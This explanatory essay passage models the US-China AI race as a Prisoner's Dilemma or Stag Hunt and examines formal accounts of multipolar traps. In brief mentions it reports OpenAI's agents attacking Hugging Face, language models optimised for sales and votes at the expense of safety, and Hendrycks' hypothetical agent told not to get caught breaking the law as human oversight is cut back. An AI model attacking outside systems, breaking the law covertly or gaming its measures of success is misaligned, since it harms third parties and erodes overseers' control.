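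Here each state compares its own policies instead of copying its rival, so harm to both states can count against racing rather than cancelling out. But a state can learn this way only from events that recur, such as cyberattacks or changes to export controls, so it has to plan to avoid a catastrophe that happens only once.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

Most models of the US-China rivalry therefore assume that states look ahead. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and moving faster while doing less to reduce risk. When both expect the benefits of being first to exceed the risks, they are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. As evidence of competitive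 pressure, Abraham and colleagues cite American export controls, Chinese industrial policies and the White House's emphasis on leadership in AI. Their model also assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which makes the contest fiercer than if both could succeed.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, in which two countries sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. American policy has an element of such sabotage, since US efforts aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

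Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the rivalry is instead a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt. Supporters of racing assume that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race could provoke a war between great powers. It would also increase the danger of losing control of the technology. States that put survival first should therefore prefer joint restraint, provided they can trust each other. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also compare the rivalry to a Stag Hunt and count trade and the prevention of dangerous misunderstandings among the gains from cooperation.

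Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that either side could be right. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards ASI or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which both states lose C.

A simplified version shows how the game changes. Suppose that two equally capable states compete for everything (W = 1), that a state racing alone always wins, and that two states with the same policy each win half the time. The payoffs to the state choosing the row are:

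| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below 2.33, racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above that threshold, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses, and the game is a Stag Hunt. A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier by lowering the threshold, which falls to 1.33 when W = 0.7.

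Even in the Stag Hunt, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With W = 1, the probability it assigns to this must exceed 81 per cent if C = 3, but only 27 per cent if C = 10. Distrust can therefore sustain a race that neither state wants. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers lack of trust the main obstacle to cooperation between the two countries and thinks talk of an "AI race" makes it worse.

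When one state is well ahead, the full model can produce a different outcome, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

The choice between racing and pausing depends on how large governments believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll from the same year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is weak evidence about the leaders who would have to pause, especially in China. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 but kept developing more powerful models.

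The evidence about China's intentions is mixed too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Critics of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But a company's roadmap doesn't show that its government would refuse a joint pause.

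Seeing both countries race would not settle the dispute, because mutual racing is stable in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. If one country could prove that it had paused, the other's response would show which game they were in, because it would keep racing in a Prisoner's Dilemma but pause as well in a Stag Hunt.

### Arms races without selection

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races without using payoffs at all. If x and y are two countries' levels of arms, then:

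dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and g and h measure its standing grievances. Arms levels stabilize if ab is greater than kl, which means that restraint outweighs reaction. Otherwise, with positive grievances, arms grow without limit. Suppose a = b = 2 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 1, each country ends up with 10 units of arms. Raising k and l to 1.5 doubles that to 20, and raising them to 2 makes arms grow without limit.

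Richardson's equations describe how countries react to each other, and no strategy spreads because it earns more. In his model, a cut by one country always leads the other to build less than it otherwise would, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, more restraint by B makes A abandon restraint faster, because A gains more from exploiting a restrained rival.

Richardson found that the equations closely fitted the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary between 1909 and 1913, but he had only four yearly changes to fit. The naval race of the same period fits less neatly. Britain and Germany responded to each other's battleship programmes for several years, until Germany began to prioritise its army in 1912. In 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit battleships, which were easy to count. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, but the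 signatories competed by building more cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

In the nuclear race, too, the rivals did not simply match each other's buildups. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and its stockpile peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads. It then shrank to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet stockpile grew to about 40,000. Each country could already destroy the other, so neither needed to match every new warhead. This restraint did not make the race safe. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of disaster during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "1 in 3 to even".

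An article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence would not restrain a race for AGI if states feared losing it more than they feared mutual destruction. According to Han and colleagues, states could have more reason for restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons, because many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals.

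Harm that fell only on the developer would be a stronger reason to pause than a shared catastrophe. In the simplified model with W = 1, if only the state whose AI wins the race suffers the harm C, pausing is better once C exceeds 5.67, even if the rival races. A state then doesn't need to trust its rival in order to pause. If both states suffer the harm, no value of C makes pausing better when the rival races. Roussel and colleagues assume that both would suffer it, which seems more realistic for a superintelligence that nobody controls. Less severe failures can also hit outsiders first, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

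### Copying and restraint in 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

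Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation fits Waltz's prediction that competitors copy success, although here one company copies another. A company can copy a developer's capabilities this way without adopting its safety policies. Distillation could either encourage or discourage racing. It brings the two countries closer to parity, where Roussel and colleagues find racing most tempting. But it also makes a lead less valuable, because a rival can copy part of it, and a smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive.

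Britain has proposed a way to coordinate restraint. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

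If the US-China rivalry is a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing would remain each country's best choice under a compact without penalties. If it is a Stag Hunt, disclosure and independent checks could give each country enough confidence in the other to pause, even without penalties. Britain's proposal is weak evidence that states will restrain themselves, because Britain is not one of the two leaders and would give up less by slowing down. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The willingness of the United States and China, both G20 members, to accept checks on their own developers would be a better test.

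## Multipolar traps and what the equations leave out

Britain's compact and the companies' calls to slow down together both rest on the idea that competitors who would all prefer restraint may be unable to sustain it alone. In the multipolar traps described in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), competitors can give up one value after another, but the replicator equation tracks the loss of only one.

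### What Alexander described

In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, the Canaanite god Moloch stands for the horrors of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for the pressures that make people maintain a system they all dislike.

One of the essay's examples is about rats on an island with plenty of food. At first they have time to make art. Once the island is full, rats that look for food instead of making art leave more offspring, so each generation contains fewer artists until none are left.

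*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, gives figures for another example, a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1. A filter that removes the waste costs its owner $300. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that then switches its filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, but if every farm switches its filter off, profits fall to zero.

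Alexander gives fourteen examples and twice tries to say what they have in common. In the first summary, one competitor gains an edge by sacrificing a value that all of them share, and the others must follow or lose their place. In the second, this continues until "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse". Together with the essay's discussion of what holds traps back, these summaries suggest five features:

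1. New ways to sacrifice a value for a competitive advantage keep appearing.
2. The value lies outside what the competition rewards.
3. Competitors who refuse the sacrifice lose their place to those who make it.
4. Relative standing returns to about what it was, but everyone's absolute welfare is lower.
5. Only coordination gives a lasting way out.

Alexander names three things besides coordination that slow the decline in a multipolar trap. Resources may be plentiful for a while. Physical limits can make further sacrifices useless, as when exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians also need customers and voters, so competition partly rewards them for giving people what they want. But Alexander thinks technology can remove all three, and he regards coordination as the only dependable protection.

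Not all of the essay's examples have these features. The first is an ordinary two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither player loses their place and nothing further happens after both defect. Several formal accounts are therefore possible, and each fits some of the examples better than others.

### A bad equilibrium

The simplest account treats a multipolar trap as a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone. *Moloch*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, defines it this way and adds that nobody can escape alone. In its example, scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with each other, although the total grant money stays the same.

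For a formal treatment, the page recommends *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book is mainly about cases where a better stable state exists but people haven't reached it. For instance, buyers and sellers may stay with an inferior classified ads site because each group expects to find the other there. If they all moved to a better site together, nobody would want to go back.

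The term "bad equilibrium" covers both this situation and the fish farmers' problem, but the two need different solutions. The first is a Stag Hunt, so a single coordinated move would solve it. The fish farmers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they all installed filters tomorrow, each farmer would still save $299 a month by switching off their own, so they would need lasting enforcement.

Economists and computer scientists measure how bad an equilibrium is by the "price of anarchy", which is the highest total payoff the players could achieve divided by their total payoff in the worst equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the price of anarchy is 3, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. In the Stag Hunt where a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter and a hare 3, it is 1.67. For the fish farms it is infinite, because the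 equilibrium leaves them with nothing. The measure is useful for comparing losses, but it doesn't show whether any player fell behind the others or whether more losses will follow.

A more recent attempt to define the problem formally has the same limits. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy":

- There are several independent actors.
- Each chooses between two actions, one of which harms the others.
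- The harmful action pays more whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if everyone chose restraint.
- Agreements to do so are hard to enforce.

Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions guarantee a single equilibrium in which everyone is worse off than if everyone had shown restraint. The proof has been checked with the proof checker Lean. Together, these two conditions describe a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The fifth condition matters when the game repeats.

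The paper's main example is working hours. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a hundred years, or about 780 hours a year. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007. Yet in 2024, average annual hours per worker in the countries Dasdan cites ranged from about 1,330 to more than 2,200. Dasdan's explanation is that a company that used higher productivity to shorten hours would lose business to companies that used it to produce more.

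Every improvement in productivity offers this choice again, so the history resembles a long series of traps. The model covers only one choice between two actions. It also holds total market revenue and workers' pay constant, so when every company expands, workers put in more hours for no more money. In reality, the extra output has let people buy much more. The model can't show whether they would have been happier with more free time, which depends on their values.

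Dasdan also scores several problems on a "Tragedy Index", where the governance of transformative AI ranks worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The index's arithmetic has been checked with the proof assistant Lean, but the scores that go into it are one person's judgements.

### The evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma

Jonah Wilberg's *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* replaces the single game with a population that follows the replicator equation. Wilberg treats the rats, low-wage employers and cancer as the essay's central examples because they involve selection over time. In the model, defectors displace cooperators until everyone is equally badly off, so it has the third and fourth features.

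The model fits the rats imperfectly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors harm the players they meet, so the average payoff falls as they spread. But a rat that gives up art need not harm any other rat. Suppose that artists multiply at a rate of 1 and other rats at 1.1, before crowding reduces both rates equally. The artists' share then falls from 99 to 1 per cent in about 92 units of time, while the average growth rate before crowding rises from 1.001 to 1.099. If payoff means reproductive success, as it does in the replicator equation, selection has raised the average payoff while removing the art that the rats valued.

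The loss appears only if welfare is measured separately from growth. If living as an artist is worth 0.5 units of growth to each rat, average welfare falls from 1.496 to 1.104 as art disappears. Most of the models in earlier sections use the average payoff to measure welfare, and by that measure the disappearance of art would count as an improvement.

Coordination is also missing from the evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player has one fixed strategy and cannot make an agreement. Wilberg at first concluded from this that someone would have to change the whole system at once, because a treaty or a reform at one company changes the payoffs in one game, whereas the model covers every interaction in the population. Alexander reached a similar view and hoped that a friendly superintelligence might make that change.

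This conclusion follows only if a whole civilisation is playing one game. The replicator equation doesn't require that, and can describe car makers, hospitals or AI developers separately, each with its own payoffs. Wilberg has since allowed payoffs to differ between parts of society, and has added repeated encounters, networks and choice of partners to the model. With those additions, cooperation can win under the conditions derived in earlier sections.

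### Competition on an imperfect measure

Other researchers study competitions judged by a proxy, a measure that differs from the competition's actual goal. Universities count publications because they want true and useful research, and hospitals count patients because they want people to be healthy. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) models what happens when competitors' survival depends on a proxy.

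The model treats the proxy and the goal as two directions, separated by an angle γ, and each competitor's practice as a third direction. If θ is the angle between the practice and the proxy, one unit of effort contributes:

to the proxy: cos θ

to the goal: cos(γ − θ)

A practice aimed only at the proxy contributes cos γ to the goal, where γ is the angle between proxy and goal. If γ is 60 degrees, a competitor that aims halfway between them adds 0.87 to each. Aiming entirely at the proxy would raise its proxy score to 1 but cut its contribution to the goal to 0.5. If γ were 120 degrees, pursuing only the proxy would harm the goal, with a contribution of −0.5.

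Competitors with the lowest scores risk permanent elimination. If the intensity of competition is set to 0.9, only the top 10 per cent are safe. Successors to the winners, with slightly altered practices, replace those eliminated. Unlike the evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma, the model includes new practices, a goal separate from success, and a rule for leaving the competition.

Yet Braganza finds that practices drift towards the proxy only until they reach a fairly stable level of corruption, rather than racing to the bottom. That level depends on how well the proxy reflects the goal and how much people care about the goal for its own sake. Some scientists, for example, may accept a shorter publication list to do careful work.

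This is a serious alternative to Alexander's picture, but it depends on people staying committed to the goal as they compete. The model keeps the strength of that commitment fixed while people's practices evolve. If less committed people won more often and trained their successors to be like them, commitment could decline too, and the level of corruption would keep rising.

How well a proxy tracks its goal might also change. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know why. Before the discovery, growers had to please customers to make money, so profit was a reasonable proxy for customers' welfare. Afterwards profit is a worse proxy, although the growers' motives have not changed. El and Zou, who trained language models to win sales, votes and online engagement, warn of a comparable risk that agents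 will improve their performance at the expense of safety.

### Selection without a game

The most general account does not include payoffs between players. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems because they meet three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: the systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. A new version can resemble an earlier one without being copied from it, as when a company trains a model from scratch but reuses successful data and methods.

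Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price, co-author of the 1973 paper on animal conflict, published in 1970. Suppose competitor i has an amount z_i of some trait, such as caution, and leaves w_i successors whose amount of the trait differs from its own by Δz_i on average. If w̄ is the average number of successors, the average amount of the trait in the population changes by:

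Δz̄ = [Cov(w_i, z_i) + E(w_i Δz_i)] / w̄

The first term, a covariance, is negative if more cautious competitors leave fewer successors. The second term averages the change in caution from each competitor to its successors, weighted by the number of successors.

The replicator equation is the special case in which z_i is 1 for users of a strategy and 0 for everyone else, and successors always keep their predecessors' strategy. The second term is then zero, and the first is s(w − w̄), where s is the strategy's share and w is the number of successors each user has. Dividing this by w̄ gives the replicator equation for separate generations. New practices belong in the second term, so the replicator equation leaves them out.

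That term also covers a race to the bottom in which every competitor survives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes conscientious actors who lower their own standards to keep up with less scrupulous ones. If every developer lowered its standards by the same amount and all grew equally fast, market shares would stay constant and the covariance would be zero, so the whole decline would appear in the second term.

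But the Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for both improvements and losses and gives no reason to expect either. Hendrycks argues separately for expecting losses. A company might relax an agent's instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives the agent more options. If the agent then works for months without needing correction, the company might cut back human oversight to save money. Each change makes the next easier to justify, much as in Alexander's traps.

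Whether such agents spread depends on how customers, courts and other companies respond to them. Hendrycks acknowledges that being useful also helps an AI system spread, though so does merely appearing useful. Lewontin's three conditions are therefore enough to expect selection among AI systems, but they don't by themselves imply that selfish systems will win.

None of these accounts has all five features:

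| Account | New sacrifices keep appearing | Value lies outside the rewards | Those who refuse lose their place | Equal standing, lower welfare | Only coordination helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad equilibrium | No | No | No | Yes, if players are alike | Yes |
| Dasdan's structural tragedy | No, two fixed actions | No | No | Yes, if players are alike | Yes, but enforcement is hard |
| Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma | No, two fixed strategies | No | Yes | Yes | No, players cannot coordinate |
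| Competition on a proxy | Partly, within a fixed range | Yes | Yes | Partly, the decline levels off | No, conscience and better proxies help |
| Price equation | It can record them but not predict them | Yes, if the trait is the value | Yes, if selection is against them | Not implied | Not implied |

### One sacrifice after another

The first column matters most for the models of AI races. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero under the replicator equation, so the equation can show how an existing sacrifice spreads but not how a new one arises. Adding mutation to a finite population doesn't introduce new sacrifices either, because mutants in those models are limited to the same short list of strategies as everyone else.

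An example shows what a series of sacrifices would look like. Suppose all competitors earn 3. Someone discovers a practice that raises its user's payoff by 0.1 and lowers everyone's payoff, including the user's, by 0.3 times the share of competitors using it. Writing x for that share:

payoff to users: 3.1 − 0.3x

payoff to everyone else: 3 − 0.3x

The shared cost cancels out of the comparison, so users are always 0.1 ahead and the practice spreads at the rate:

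dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x)

The practice takes about 92 units of time to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of competitors. Its first users earn almost 3.1, compared with the 3 that everyone earned before. Once a third of competitors have adopted it, even its users earn less than 3. When it is universal, everyone earns 2.8, but a competitor that gave it up alone would drop to 2.7.

This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and here the replicator equation stops. Now suppose someone discovers a second practice with the same effects, then a third, and so on. The losses add up:

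| Practices in universal use | Payoff to everyone | Payoff to a lone competitor that refuses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

After ten practices have spread, everyone earns the same payoff, 1 instead of 3. If the practices spread by imitation, the original competitors may all remain, with their old market shares. If they spread by growth, the companies that adopted each practice first now hold nearly the whole market. These companies are larger, but each dollar of their capital earns less than it did at the start. Alexander's third and fourth features therefore need not occur together, because competitors can return to their old standing only if most of them adopt the practices before they lose their market share.

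The speed of the decline depends mainly on how often new practices appear. If one appears every 200 units of time, everyone's payoff falls by an average of 0.001 per unit. Doubling the strength of selection would cut the time each practice takes to spread from 92 to 46 units, but the long-run decline would be just as fast because new practices would appear no more often. We therefore can't estimate how often people will find new corners to cut from how quickly careless developers spread.

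The forest described earlier comes closer to a trap than the two-strategy models do, because slightly taller trees keep appearing. But the trees compete only on height, and growth stops once the trunk takes too many resources. In a trap in Alexander's sense, competitors could keep going by sacrificing something else.

New practices can also be good for everyone. Suppose some raise the user's payoff by 0.1 and, once universal, raise everyone's by another 0.3. They spread as fast as the harmful ones because users have the same 0.1 advantage, but each raises the common payoff by 0.4 instead of lowering it by 0.2. If a third of new practices were beneficial, the gains and losses would balance. If more than a third were, competition would make everyone better off over time, even though it would keep producing Prisoner's Dilemmas.

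A third kind of practice might lower its user's payoff by 0.1 and raise everyone's by 0.3. Every competitor would gain 0.2 if all of them adopted it, but selection would remove it. Coordination is therefore valuable for sustaining beneficial practices as well as blocking harmful ones.

### The case against Moloch

Much of the disagreement about Alexander's essay is over whether traps or cooperation are more common in practice. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* accepts that bad incentives cause many problems but argues that the essay is too pessimistic. People usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation. In experiments, many people, including actual prisoners, cooperate even when they play only once. Malthus was broadly right that populations were trapped at subsistence until the Industrial Revolution, when new technology freed them without anyone setting out to escape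 the trap.

The reply also rejects Alexander's comparison of markets with evolution. Unlike evolution, people could see an asteroid coming and act. Companies can also learn from one another and sometimes agree to end a destructive contest. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing so hard that many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks. The two companies merged on equal terms because they feared the technology bubble would burst and ruin them both.

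This is a good objection to assuming that companies can only copy what has already worked. But mergers and cartels can hurt customers, and they are harder to arrange among many competitors, or among competitors under rival governments, than between two companies in one country, as in the PayPal merger.

Wilberg responds to such optimism by arguing that today's cooperation may depend on a temporary abundance of resources. Alexander compares this abundance to a whale carcass on the sea floor, which feeds its finders well until others arrive and finish it. The comparison may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if every example of successful cooperation counts as temporary, no amount of cooperation could be evidence against the trap.

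Richard Ngo's *Meditations on Mot* makes a different objection through a dialogue between two friends. One blames the world's problems on Mot, another Canaanite god, who represents lack of technology and is responsible for the diseases doctors can't cure and the absence of flying cars. The other replies that no force is holding technology back, because the world simply starts without advanced technology. The first friend then asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

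On this view, coordination is something people have to invent and build. Limited liability companies may have done as much for prosperity as the steam engine, yet people don't explain their absence in earlier centuries by invoking a god. Ngo's dialogue suggests keeping Moloch as a rallying cry but no longer using it as an explanation. It also criticises Alexander for describing the opposite of a trap as a garden with a single gardener, because this treats coordination as if it meant putting one person in charge, and dictators have often come to power by promising unity.

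Wilberg replies that the replicator equation supplies a unifying force, because it drives cooperation down as reliably as gravity pulls on a pendulum. But it drives cooperation up just as reliably in a Harmony game, where cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do. The payoffs determine the direction, so the equation alone doesn't show that civilisation is getting worse.

Ngo's argument is strongest for benefits that people have never had, such as a better system of scientific publishing, and weaker for losses. In the example with ten practices, everyone started with 3 and ended with 1, and "lack of coordination" describes both states equally well. An explanation of the decline has to include the new practices that arrived in between, which rewarded their users at others' expense.

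Another objection in the dialogue is that terms such as "coordination failure" suggest a sharp line between enough coordination and too little. A measure such as the price of anarchy avoids this by putting the loss on a scale. One reader replied to Ngo that coordination still deserves special attention because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build.

Technology can change coordination too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could negotiate in private, report only the deal and forget everything else they learned. Rivals could then seek an agreement without revealing their secrets. The paper also warns of "value erosion", in which competition leads people to hand over more and more of society to AI systems whether or not this makes them better off in the long run. A forecast would have to estimate which of these developments will come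 faster, and no equation in this field provides that estimate.

### What a definition would need

*Moloch*, an early post replying to Alexander by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed studying the subject under the name "stable value-losing civilization attractors". It also cautioned that an optimisation process need not destroy everything people care about. A formal definition would have to allow for processes that do as well as those that don't, and the accounts above suggest what it should contain.

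A model of multipolar traps would first need a source of new strategies. It could specify how often new strategies appear and how likely each is to help or harm its user and everyone else. Those probabilities could change over time. Alexander's fear about technology is, in effect, that harmful strategies will become more common as physical limits disappear.

Second, the models would need a measure of welfare separate from payoff. The rats' art, the coffee drinkers' health and the safety of people outside the AI industry may all decline while competitors' payoffs rise. People will disagree about what the measure should include, but a model without one counts only what helps competitors spread.

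The next addition would be a rule for exit, which can change the outcome for the fish farms. A farm with a filter always earns $300 less than one without. When 700 farms have switched their filters off, they earn $300 each and the 300 farms with filters earn nothing. If those 300 close for good, the 700 polluting farms can keep earning $300 each. If new farms without filters replace them, profits fall to zero. No farm with a filter survives in either case. Under the replicator equation, the share of farms with filters would shrink without ever reaching zero, and no new farms would enter.

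Finally, the definition would need a test to distinguish a trap from an ordinary dilemma. A practice can be called a sacrifice if it gives its users an advantage over other competitors, however many of them already use it, but lowers welfare once everyone does. An ordinary dilemma involves one sacrifice, and welfare stops falling when that practice is universal. A trap would be a process that keeps producing new sacrifices faster than beneficial practices or agreements can offset them. An observer would have to follow an industry through several rounds of adoption to tell which it was in.

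The record in AI is still too short and too mixed to establish a multipolar trap. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause looks like a precaution sacrificed to competition, since the company cited its competitors as the reason. Later that year, however, OpenAI introduced costly new monitoring, and six companies agreed to outside audits. Evidence of a trap would be several developers abandoning precautions one after another, while those that held out lost customers, staff or investment to the rest.
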